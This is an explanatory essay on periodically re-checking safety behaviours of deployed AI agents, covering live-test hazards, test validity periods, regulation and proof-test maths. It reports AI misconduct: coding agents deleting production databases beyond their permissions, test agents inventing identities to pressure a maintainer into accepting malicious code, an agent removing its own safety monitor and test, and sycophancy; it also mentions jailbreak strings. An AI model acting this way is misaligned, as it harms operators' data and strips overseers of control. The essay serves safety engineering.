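# Re-checking the safety of deployed AI systems on a schedule when live tests are risky

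## Which safety behaviours need re-checking, and why a live test can do harm

An AI system that passes its safety tests before release can later lose a behaviour that those tests confirmed. The developer may update the model, the company running it may rewrite its instructions or connect a new tool, and users bring situations that nobody anticipated. *Re-verification* means checking after release that a safe behaviour established earlier still holds. This is routine for many behaviours, but it is difficult for those that prevent serious accidents, because the most direct check is to create the dangerous situation and see what the system does.

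Safety checks need to cover the whole *deployed system*, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, filters and monitors, as real users meet it. Some AI systems, called agents, act through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that an agent's model can be well trained and still be exploited through a badly configured harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its commands), an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. So two companies can run the same model, but only one of them may have a safe system.

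A *safety property* is a stated behaviour that a deployed system must keep, such as stopping when told to. A *demand* is an occasion in real use when the system needs to behave that way. A *hidden failure* is the loss of a safety property that goes unnoticed, while the system runs normally, until a demand or a test reveals it. A *live test* deliberately creates a demand in the running system, where a failure has real effects.

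### A coding agent with a production database

Consider a coding agent with write access to a company's production database, which holds its customers' live records. The agent is supposed to stop and ask a person when it gets a warning that a command is destructive. Each such warning is a demand on this safety behaviour. If an update leaves the agent inclined to continue despite the warnings, it will still write good code and answer questions sensibly, so the failure will stay hidden until the next warning.

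Something close to this happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses and was using the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as an agent. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment (a separate copy for trying out changes) when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it without being asked. It used an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited function, but the token carried broad powers at Railway, the company's cloud provider. With one command, the agent deleted a storage volume holding the production database and the backups. In a post quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the founder, Jer Crane, complained that Railway's interface had required no confirmation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue,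 deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. The newest usable backup was three months old, and Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes staff rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later told Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that it had restored the data.

The only warning against the deletion was text in the agent's instructions. Its exact wording matters because anyone who wants to re-check a property first has to write down what the property is. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes a ban on destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards, as Business Today reproduces it, is narrower and forbids only destructive *git*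 commands. Git is a tool programmers use to track versions of their code, and it has nothing to do with database volumes. The agent's "confession" treated the rule as covering the deletion anyway, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted.

A company also cannot assume that a newer model will have the same behaviour. Three months later, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

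### Between release tests and monitoring

Re-verification checks a safety behaviour in a deployed system by creating a situation that calls for it. Pre-release evaluation, by contrast, happens before anyone relies on the system, and often before anyone knows which tools and permissions it will have. Ordinary monitoring covers the running system but records only the behaviour that real use happens to trigger. If no warning about a destructive command came up in March, the March logs cannot show whether the agent would have stopped.

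Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed current practice in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that draws on three workshops in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They use "monitoring" for any measurement after deployment, including evaluation, so the term covers re-verification. They argue for monitoring because release tests mostly take place in controlled environments, a model can behave differently on two runs with the same input, and real use varies more than any test set. They also note that some models detect when someone is evaluating them. Developers therefore need to complement release tests with repeated testing and verification after deployment.

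How to do this is much less settled. Workshop participants told NIST that they had no standards to work against and that it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". They wanted baselines, and thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review. They said outside evaluations were often one-off, and one participant could not say what the plan was after someone found an anomaly. How often to re-evaluate, what should trigger a re-evaluation and when to stop all appear as open questions. The literature review ends in June 2025, so it may miss newer practice, but NIST's March 2026 announcement, *New Report*, still lists the right cadence as unresolved.

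### Behaviours that real use rarely calls on

Ordinary use tests some properties all day, such as honesty in a customer-service assistant. If the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and an update makes one in a hundred false, the logs gain about 100 false answers daily. A reviewer who reads 300 answers at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer must be able to recognise a false answer, and Rao and colleagues report that correct labels for live data are often late, expensive or missing. Even so, the logs contain evidence of the problem from the first day.

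Some safety behaviours are needed only rarely, such as stopping on command, leaving alone a password found in a file, or asking before running a destructive command. If these occasions arise at random, twice a year on average, then the average wait between losing the behaviour and next needing it is six months, and in about one year out of seven it isn't needed at all. Until it is needed, the logs look exactly like those of a healthy system. Only behaviours of this kind can stay broken for long without leaving anything for a diligent reviewer to find, and the event that reveals the loss may well be the accident the behaviour was meant to prevent.

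Such demands appear to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions that an agent takes through a tool) and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, including ordinary actions such as emailing a customer. The figure is rough because Claude did the classifying, Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, and some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably tests. Commands that would wipe a database must be a small fraction of the 0.8%. Cursor, which makes the editor in the PocketOS case, says that only a small share of agent actions reach the classifier that decides whether to allow or block them, since fixed lists of permitted commands and isolation cover many of the rest.

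An agent's everyday caution shows very little about how cautious it will be in rare situations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often stops itself, and in 11% of the stops in Anthropic's sample it did so to get approval or confirmation before acting. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that asks about file names all week may still delete something without asking when that would fix a problem.

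### How a live test does harm

The obvious way to check for a hidden failure is to create the conditions that should trigger the safeguard, but this can cause an accident if the safeguard has failed. On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 left Perpignan, in southern France, for a check flight at the end of a lease. The programme included a test of the automatic protection that keeps the aircraft from pitching up so steeply that the wings lose lift. This protection depends on sensors that measure the angle of the airflow. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) recounts that maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly covering these sensors, and the water that got in froze at altitude. According to BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, two of the sensors stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet. Unaware of this, the crew later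 slowed the aircraft to trigger the protection. The aircraft stalled, and all seven people on board died.

Here the failed test was itself the accident. FlightGlobal reports that Airbus requires this check at about 14,000 feet, which leaves height for a recovery. The crew tried it much lower, and the aircraft rolled past the vertical and pitched down barely 90 seconds after they began. A BEA paper, *Hands across the sea* (2011), describes them as "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protection, meaning that they expected it to work. They had left themselves little height to recover if it failed.

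A coding agent caused a milder incident of this kind in July 2025. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent of Replit, a software-development platform, during a declared freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had not set out to test the freeze, but the incident showed that the agent could violate it and did the same damage as a failed live test.

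A live test may also require someone to switch off a safeguard, since a working safeguard can hide the behaviour being tested. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which staff gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, after deliberately turning off the developers' misuse filters and leaving internet access open. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in all. AISI was measuring what the models could do, not re-checking a deployed system, and it stresses that the public cannot get the models in this configuration. But re-checking a deployed system with its filters off carries a similar risk, because the filters no longer block the actions they would have caught.

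The people affected had never agreed to take part. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also entered the real systems of three outside organisations during evaluations.

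Live tests can also leave behind material that has to be cleaned up, and they can trigger a security response. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. Traffic through an anonymity network had revealed the episode. AISI's security staff responded as they would to any incident. They stopped every run within an hour and shut off internal access to the most capable models. A live test of the database agent would have similar effects on a smaller scale, putting false entries in an audit log and waking an engineer at night. Warning the engineer beforehand avoids the disruption, but then the test no longer covers the engineer's response.

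The database agent is too risky to test live. Suppose the company lets the agent approach the real delete command, and the agent stops. A single run proves little, because results can vary between runs. When Cursor tested its own classifier, it looked for cases that gave different results when repeated, such as six "allow" and four "block". So the company has to repeat the test. If the agent goes ahead with the deletion in 2% of cases, then 50 live trials carry a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, about 64%, of losing the database at least once. Running fewer trials would be safer but more likely to miss the fault, because a trial reveals the fault only when the agent deletes the data.

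Taking a backup first gives limited protection. PocketOS lost its backups because they were on the same volume as its data. A separate copy that someone has already restored successfully would limit the data loss, but not the outage. Blocking the agent's command before it reaches the database is better, but this is no longer a full live test, because it checks only which command the agent chooses and not the whole chain from warning to consequence.

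### The alternatives

That arrangement is one of several that trade some realism for safety. A full live test is still reasonable where failure would do little harm and could be reversed, as when an operator checks that a chatbot ends a conversation on request. For other behaviours, the choice of test depends on which part of the behaviour is in doubt, and on whether a model that may recognise a test behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

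| Method | How it works | What it risks | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | People or programs read the records of real use | Users' privacy; a hidden failure lasts until the next demand | Behaviour on demands that happened to arise |
| Replay | The model receives recorded situations and gives new responses, which nobody carries out | Exposure of private records | The model's next step in a real situation, but not what would have followed |
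| Sandbox | The agent acts freely in an isolated imitation of the live environment | A leak into real systems | A whole course of action, as far as the imitation is faithful |
| Partial test | Testers exercise one piece of the live system, such as the filter that blocks deletions, and hold back the dangerous step | Small disturbances; false confidence about the untested pieces | Whether that piece works |
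| Full live test | Testers create a real demand in the running system | The accident itself, and harm to people who never agreed | Whether the whole system kept the property on that occasion |

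## When an earlier test result stops being valid

Suppose the company with the database agent tests it on 1 March. It gives the agent 200 tasks in which a destructive command triggers a warning, and it blocks every command before it reaches the database. The agent stops and asks each time. That result describes one model with one set of instructions and tools, on one set of tasks. The *validity period* of a test result is how long, or under what conditions, the company may still rely on it.

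A test result can expire on a set date or when something it depended on changes, such as the agent's instructions. If the company uses a date, it decides in advance that the March result lapses on 1 June, whatever happens in between. A change is usually the better reason to test again, because a model's *weights*, the numbers that are set in training and determine its responses, don't wear out with use. If nothing about the agent, its work or its users has changed, the March result is as good in June as it was in March. But many relevant changes happen out of the operator's sight, and a change can't prompt a new test if nobody notices it. An expiry date is needed for those unnoticed changes, so the right date depends on how often they happen and how soon the next demand is likely.

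### A new version of the model

Most operators use a developer's model through an API, an interface that lets one company's program send requests to another's. An operator that requests the model by a general name may not notice a version change, because the developer can point that name at a newer version. Many developers also offer dated versions that they promise not to change until they retire them, which lets operators plan the switch. Any new version calls for a repeat of the whole original test, whether or not the switch was planned, because training can alter any behaviour.

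An early study showed how much a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In their first draft, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tested numbers that weren't, the March version called nearly all of them prime too, while the June version tended to say they weren't. They interpreted this as a change in the model's default guess, with little change in its ability to identify primes.

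Chen and colleagues then added non-prime numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The 84% suggests that the March version was not just guessing, since always answering "prime" would have scored 50%. The criticism is stronger for their programming test. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks. Most of the June programs ran once the researchers removed these marks.

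A change of format may have little to do with a model's ability, but it can still break a deployed system. If the database agent's harness pauses only when it finds the exact words "approval needed", and a new version writes "I need your approval", the command may run even though the model correctly asked for approval. The study also found improvements, so an old result can understate a model's safety as well as overstate it. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and a well-known trick for getting round its refusals worked much less often.

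Testing a new version is not enough if the tests don't measure the property that changed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its pre-release offline evaluations had generally looked good and that small trials with real users had suggested people liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

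OpenAI knew about this event because it had made the change itself. It tested the new model before release but had no current result for the property that failed. An operator should therefore list every safety property it relies on and test each one after an update, including those that have never caused problems.

### Detecting a silent change of model

An operator that suspects an unannounced change to the model behind an API can test for one statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of replies to the same prompts, one from a model known to be the right one and one from the API. Individual replies vary even when the model stays the same, so the test has to compare the distributions of replies in the two samples.

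Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, starts from a score for how similar two replies are. The tester adds the average similarity within the old sample to the average within the new one, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two samples. Suppose the model used to answer a prompt with "stop" 90% of the time and "continue" otherwise, and now answers "stop" only 70% of the time. If identical replies score 1 and different replies score 0, the average similarity is 0.82 within the old sample, 0.58 within the new one and 0.66 between the two. The measure is then 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If the model had not changed, it would be close to zero. For longer replies, Gao and colleagues score similarity by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character.

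The tester then needs to know whether 0.08 could be due to chance. A standard method is to pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the measure, then repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as 0.08, the tester concludes that the API's replies have changed.

Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) for Meta's openly published Llama models. Replies from 11 of them differed from those of Meta's released weights. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test typically detected an alteration about 77% of the time. Nobody outside the developer has the original weights of a closed model, so the operator has to save reference replies on the day of the safety test. Some APIs also reveal the probabilities the model assigns to its next word. Chauvin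 and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that comparing these probabilities for a single word of output makes frequent checks cheap.

Tests that detect changes in an agent's replies are useful for triggering re-verification, but they are a poor substitute for it. A change in the replies doesn't show whether the agent still stops at warnings, and a harmless difference in the provider's hardware or software can cause an alarm. An operator that runs the test daily at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. The test can also miss a change that appears only in situations its prompts don't cover. The operator can reduce that risk by adding prompts about destructive commands to the reference set.

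### Changes to instructions, tools, permissions and filters

The operator makes most of these changes itself and so should notice them, but the person editing the instructions may not know that a safety result depended on them. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed an update to the software around the chatbot, which had brought old instructions back into use for about 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not the cause. A check of the model's version alone would have missed this change.

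When the agent's instructions change, the operator can rerun the original test cases unchanged, because the situations are the same. A new tool needs new cases, because the old ones never gave the agent a chance to misuse it. For example, if the database agent gains a tool for managing cloud storage, 200 successful tests with database commands don't show whether it will stop before deleting a storage volume.

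New permissions may not change how an agent behaves, but they can make its mistakes far more harmful. The PocketOS agent found a token with much broader permissions than its owners had intended. A company might accept an agent that wrongly proceeds once in 500 cases if it can damage only a staging copy, but reject the same agent if it can reach production. After widening a permission, the operator should check what the agent can now reach, then decide whether the old test was large enough given the harm the agent could do.

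The danger with filters is that they can be off while everyone believes they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors conversed with its models to provide training feedback. About 50,000 people had this access. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic, so a reviewer reading the usual logs would have found no sign of trouble for eleven months.

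Anthropic later had a Claude model search every message people had sent during that time. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that similar undiscovered gaps were now more likely. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from the "very low" it published at the time to low.

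The error in this case was to assume that the filters worked on every route. They may have worked perfectly on the public service, and no test result had expired. A filter's test result should list the routes it covers. The follow-up check is to take a harmless item that the filter should block, send it through every route, including internal ones, and confirm that it is blocked and logged.

Operators increasingly let AI agents make such changes for them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent doing routine engineering work had removed a safety monitor and the test that ensured the monitor was present, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. Companies that let agents edit their systems need to keep the check, and the record of when it last ran, where the agents can't change them.

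### New users, new attacks and better tests

A result can also go out of date while the system stays the same, most simply because a new group of people starts using it. Suppose only engineers used the database agent in March, and in May the finance department starts using it to tidy up old invoices. The finance staff phrase requests differently, and they may approve a warning they don't understand. The operator can see new accounts and new topics in its usage records, but nobody will connect them to the March test unless that is someone's job. The operator can check for this problem by comparing a sample of recent requests with the test cases, and writing new cases for any common type of request that the test lacked. An average over all users can hide a high rate of misbehaviour in a small group.

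A new attack can invalidate a test result with little warning, even if the model hasn't changed. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find strings of seemingly meaningless text that made models comply with harmful requests. They developed the strings on models with public weights, but many also worked on commercial models they could reach only through an API. Earlier refusal tests of those commercial models were still accurate for the attacks the testers had tried, but they no longer supported the claim that the models would refuse harmful requests from a determined attacker. An operator will miss a new attack like this unless it follows security research or its supplier alerts it. When it learns of one, it should test whether the safety property holds against that attack straight away instead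 of waiting for the next scheduled test.

Testers also get better at drawing out behaviour. The March test might have given the database agent short tasks with an obvious warning. A later team might use tasks that last several hours, with a deadline and a broken login, and find that the agent deletes things in 3% of them. The agent may have been doing this all along. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for tests that use methods strong enough to reveal what a model can do and that reflect the conditions of real use. A marked improvement in those methods is a reason to repeat an old test, even if its result looked excellent.

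A test meant to show that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability stops being useful once every new model passes it, because it can no longer separate a slightly capable model from a very capable one. When Anthropic assessed in February 2026 whether its models could automate AI research, most of its tests of autonomous work had reached their ceiling, so it relied largely on a survey of 16 staff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk and that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had renewed its conclusion on schedule, but with weaker evidence than a working test would have given.

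### Models that learn while in use

Today a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and then releases it, so users get the model that evaluators tested. The weights change only when the developer releases a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen with *continual learning*, where the weights keep changing as people use the model. After six months, the original evaluation would no longer describe the model in use.

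The essay describes a coding assistant that learns from whether users seem satisfied. Some users push back when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate purpose, such as security testing. The assistant gradually learns to treat pushback as a reason to comply, so its refusals weaken without anyone attacking it. The weights behind its refusals also carry its other abilities, so nothing protects them from this process.

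The operator would know that its model was learning, but not when a safety property stopped holding, so having test results expire after specific events would help little. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a limit on how far the model may drift from its tested state and re-testing it automatically when it crosses that limit. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still present, which might reveal damage before the behaviour changes. Neither method is ready for use. A model that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests, so constant testing may make it better at passing them without making it safer.

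These are thought experiments, and according to the essay, continual learning had not reached leading models at scale in January 2026. But many assistants already change in a milder way, by keeping notes about their users and reading them back in later conversations. The weights stay fixed, but the model now responds to text that was absent during the test. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that users' stored memories had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. An operator whose agent has a memory can test it with an empty memory and with copies of well-filled ones. The operator can also clear the memory at set intervals to return the agent to a tested state.

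### Stating the validity period in advance

This would be easier for operators if each test result stated when it expires. Brundage and colleagues propose this for audits in which outside experts use confidential information to check the safety claims of leading AI developers. They warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore say each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model, and define which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. If one of those changes occurs, the certificate is automatically downgraded until someone has reviewed it. Alternatively, they suggest giving the certificate a fixed end date.

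They also base the frequency of each check on how fast the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time. For the database agent, this might mean automatically comparing its permissions with the tested list every day, fully re-testing it at every model change, and reviewing who is allowed to approve changes every year.

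It is hard to decide which changes should invalidate a test result. If every edit voids the certificate, a company that edits its system's instructions daily will either test constantly or start ignoring expired certificates. Brundage and colleagues caution against overreacting and acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certification. The size of an edit is a poor guide, since restoring one line of instructions can do more damage than completely redesigning the interface. A company could instead run a small set of test cases after every change and save the full test for a new model, a new tool or a failure in the small set. This would catch large drops quickly, but a drop from 100% to 98% would probably go unnoticed until the next full test.

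Anthropic has tried tying a test result's validity to a model's abilities. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) set conditions under which the existing analysis would still cover a later model, and Claude Opus 4.1 met them. The February 2026 assessment of automated research applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so, as METR noted, it did not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. A capability limit makes sense when the safety argument is that a model *cannot* do something. It is much less useful for a property such as stopping at a warning, because a new model with the same abilities may be more likely to continue.

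Even when a developer argues that a model is unable to cause severe harm, it can be unclear how long that argument stays valid. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share. Google DeepMind argued that the model would need both great stealth and an understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and that it fell short. Six outside reviewers examined the safety case for a total of about four person-months, with limited contact with Google DeepMind. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and what justifies that duration.

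Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the level of ability it considers critical. If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level. This safety margin lets one result cover models that nobody has tested yet. But some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase them. The reviewers therefore want the safety case to specify which observed behaviour would make it invalid. They also could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards, so a reader can't judge whether adding a tool would invalidate it.

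### What company policies and laws require

Published schedules mostly set deadlines for written reports and analyses, and let the developer decide when to test. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the state of its models no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also produce an extra analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a riskier model that it uses only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic recognising the added risk.

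Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to include evaluation results for the models it covers, but it does not say how often to rerun those evaluations, so a new report can contain an old result. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as described or to report changes, usually in the next Risk Report. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

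A regular report can be useful even without a new test, because the company has to re-examine its old conclusions to write it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but made the change to reflect its uncertainty. That is a sensible response to doubt about a result, but it doesn't establish whether the models had changed.

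Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set in advance, such as after a certain time or when the model gains new tools. They repeat the full risk assessment if they have reason to think their earlier justification no longer holds. Possible reasons include incidents, changed use and better evaluation methods. They also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that have not changed.

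Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems (such as those that screen job applicants) apply, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. They must also repeat the *conformity assessment*, the formal check that a system meets the law's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

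| Rule | What recurs | What brings an earlier update | New test or new document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Document; no set interval for repeating tests |
| EU code of practice | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Reason to doubt the earlier justification | Both: lighter tests at trigger points, and a full assessment when doubt arises |
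| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Continuous collection and analysis of performance data | Substantial modification | New conformity assessment after such a modification; no periodic live test |
| California SB 53, large developers | Yearly review of the published safety framework; regular summaries of risk from internal use | A new or substantially modified model | Document, including a summary of risk assessments |
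| New York RAISE Act | Yearly review of the safety framework | Changes to the framework | Document |

California's law, SB 53, lets developers choose their own assessment methods, provided they publish and follow them. This flexibility is reasonable because tests in this field go out of date quickly, but it also lets a developer meet every deadline with a test that is no longer informative.

Most of these rules don't apply to a company that runs a database agent on a rented model. The California and New York laws and the EU code are aimed at developers of the most powerful models, and an ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. The model supplier's Risk Report can't cover the company's own instructions and permissions, even if it describes the model well. Unless a contract or an industry regulator requires more, the company has to set its own expiry date for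 the March result.

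## How often to re-check, and how many test cases to run

Industrial safety engineers have a standard way to calculate such a date. Many of the devices they look after do nothing until an emergency, such as a valve that closes a gas pipeline when the pressure gets too high. The valve can be jammed open for months without anyone noticing, because the plant runs normally with it open. So technicians carry out a *proof test* at fixed intervals, operating the device to reveal any hidden failure. The International Electrotechnical Commission covers these tests in two standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process industries such as oil and chemicals. According to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, operators following the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 should calculate how likely the device is to fail when needed and set the test frequency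 from that. A company can do much the same calculation for its database agent.

### The proof-test formula

Suppose the agent stops respecting warnings r times a year on average, at random moments, and the company tests it every T years. Assume for now that the test reveals every loss and that the company repairs it at once. The chance of a loss within one interval is then about rT, provided rT is small. A loss is as likely to come early in the interval as late, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, T/2. The expected broken time per interval is therefore rT × T/2. Dividing by the length of the interval gives:

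share of time broken ≈ rT/2

If demands arrive at random, this is also the chance that the property is broken when one arrives. If r = 0.1 (one loss in ten years on average) and the company tests every six months (T = 0.5), the property is broken 2.5% of the time. These inputs, like those in the examples below, are illustrative. The company can also choose T to meet a target. A target of 1% would require a test every 0.2 years, or about every ten weeks.

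In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen list the assumptions behind this formula. The test conditions must match those of a real demand, the test must reveal every hidden failure and cause no new ones, and the repair must leave the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic but close enough in some cases. The match between test and real demand is especially doubtful for an AI agent.

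### Failures the test can't reveal

*Test coverage*, written c, is the share of possible failures that a given test would reveal. If the company blocks the agent's commands before they reach the database, for example, the test can't reveal a fault further down the chain. Such a fault stays hidden until a demand exposes it or the company does something more thorough. In a plant, that is an overhaul that renews the whole device. For the agent, it might mean rebuilding the system from a known good state and running it on a complete copy of production that it is free to destroy. If the company does this every L years, the formula has two parts:

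share of time broken ≈ c·rT/2 + (1−c)·rL/2

With coverage of 0.6 and a full renewal every two years, failures the test can detect contribute 1.5% and the others 4%. The total is 5.5%, more than twice the figure for a perfect test. For this agent, improving coverage helps more than testing more often. Testing every three months instead of every six lowers the total only to 4.75%, and testing every hour would still leave about 4%. Raising coverage from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers it to 4% without extra tests, and a full renewal every year instead of every two lowers it to 3.5%.

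*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, shows the same effect in a shutdown valve, also with invented numbers. A full test every four years leaves the valve unable to respond 3.2% of the time. A partial test, which moves the valve only part of the way, cuts this to 1.5% if done every three months. Doing it every hour would get no lower than 1.4%, because failures that the partial test doesn't check for account for most of the remaining time the valve can't respond.

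These are modest levels of safety by industrial standards. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four levels, and the lowest allows failure on 1% to 10% of demands, according to Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg Due to changes during the operational lifetime* (2021). Both 2.5% and 5.5% fall in that range, so reporting only the level would hide that poor coverage had more than doubled the risk.

The hard part is estimating c. Rausand and Lundteigen suggest listing the ways the device can fail, estimating how common each is and how likely the test is to catch it, and adding up the products. Suppose half of the agent's losses would come from a new model that ignores warnings everywhere, and the test catches 90% of those. Another 30% would come from changes to the harness, and the test catches 40% of them. The remaining 20% show up only in tasks that last for hours, and the test catches 15% of them.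 Coverage is then 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.6. The percentages are guesses, but the exercise shows where to improve the test. Extra cases for the first kind of loss could add at most 0.05 to the coverage, while a proper test of the harness could add up to 0.18.

### When the test itself can do harm

The formula so far leaves out any harm from testing, so more testing always looks better. At US nuclear plants, however, a test of standby equipment could trip the reactor, and repeated starts wore out the emergency diesel generators. Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992) responded to complaints that regulators required tests "too much too often". In *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, they compared the risk that each test detected with the risk that it caused.

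A simple version of this comparison gives the best interval. Let each test have a chance h of causing harm of size H. With 1/T tests a year, the yearly harm from testing is hH/T. Let there be d demands a year, each costing C if the property is broken. With a perfect test, the yearly cost of failed demands is then d × C × rT/2. Longer intervals reduce the first cost and raise the second, and the total is lowest where the two are equal:

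best T = √(2hH / (r·d·C))

Suppose r = 0.1, the agent faces two demands a year, and a harmful test does as much damage as a failed demand. The best interval between tests is then 0.1 years, or about five weeks, if one test in 1,000 does harm, and a year if one test in ten does.

The one-year answer is doubtful because the tests are too far apart for the proof-test formula. HSE restricts the formula to devices that face at most one demand a year, and advises that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be well below 1. Otherwise a real demand will usually expose the failure before a test does. The agent faces two demands a year, which is already over HSE's limit. With tests every five weeks the product is only 0.2, so the formula is still a fair approximation, but with yearly tests the product is 2.

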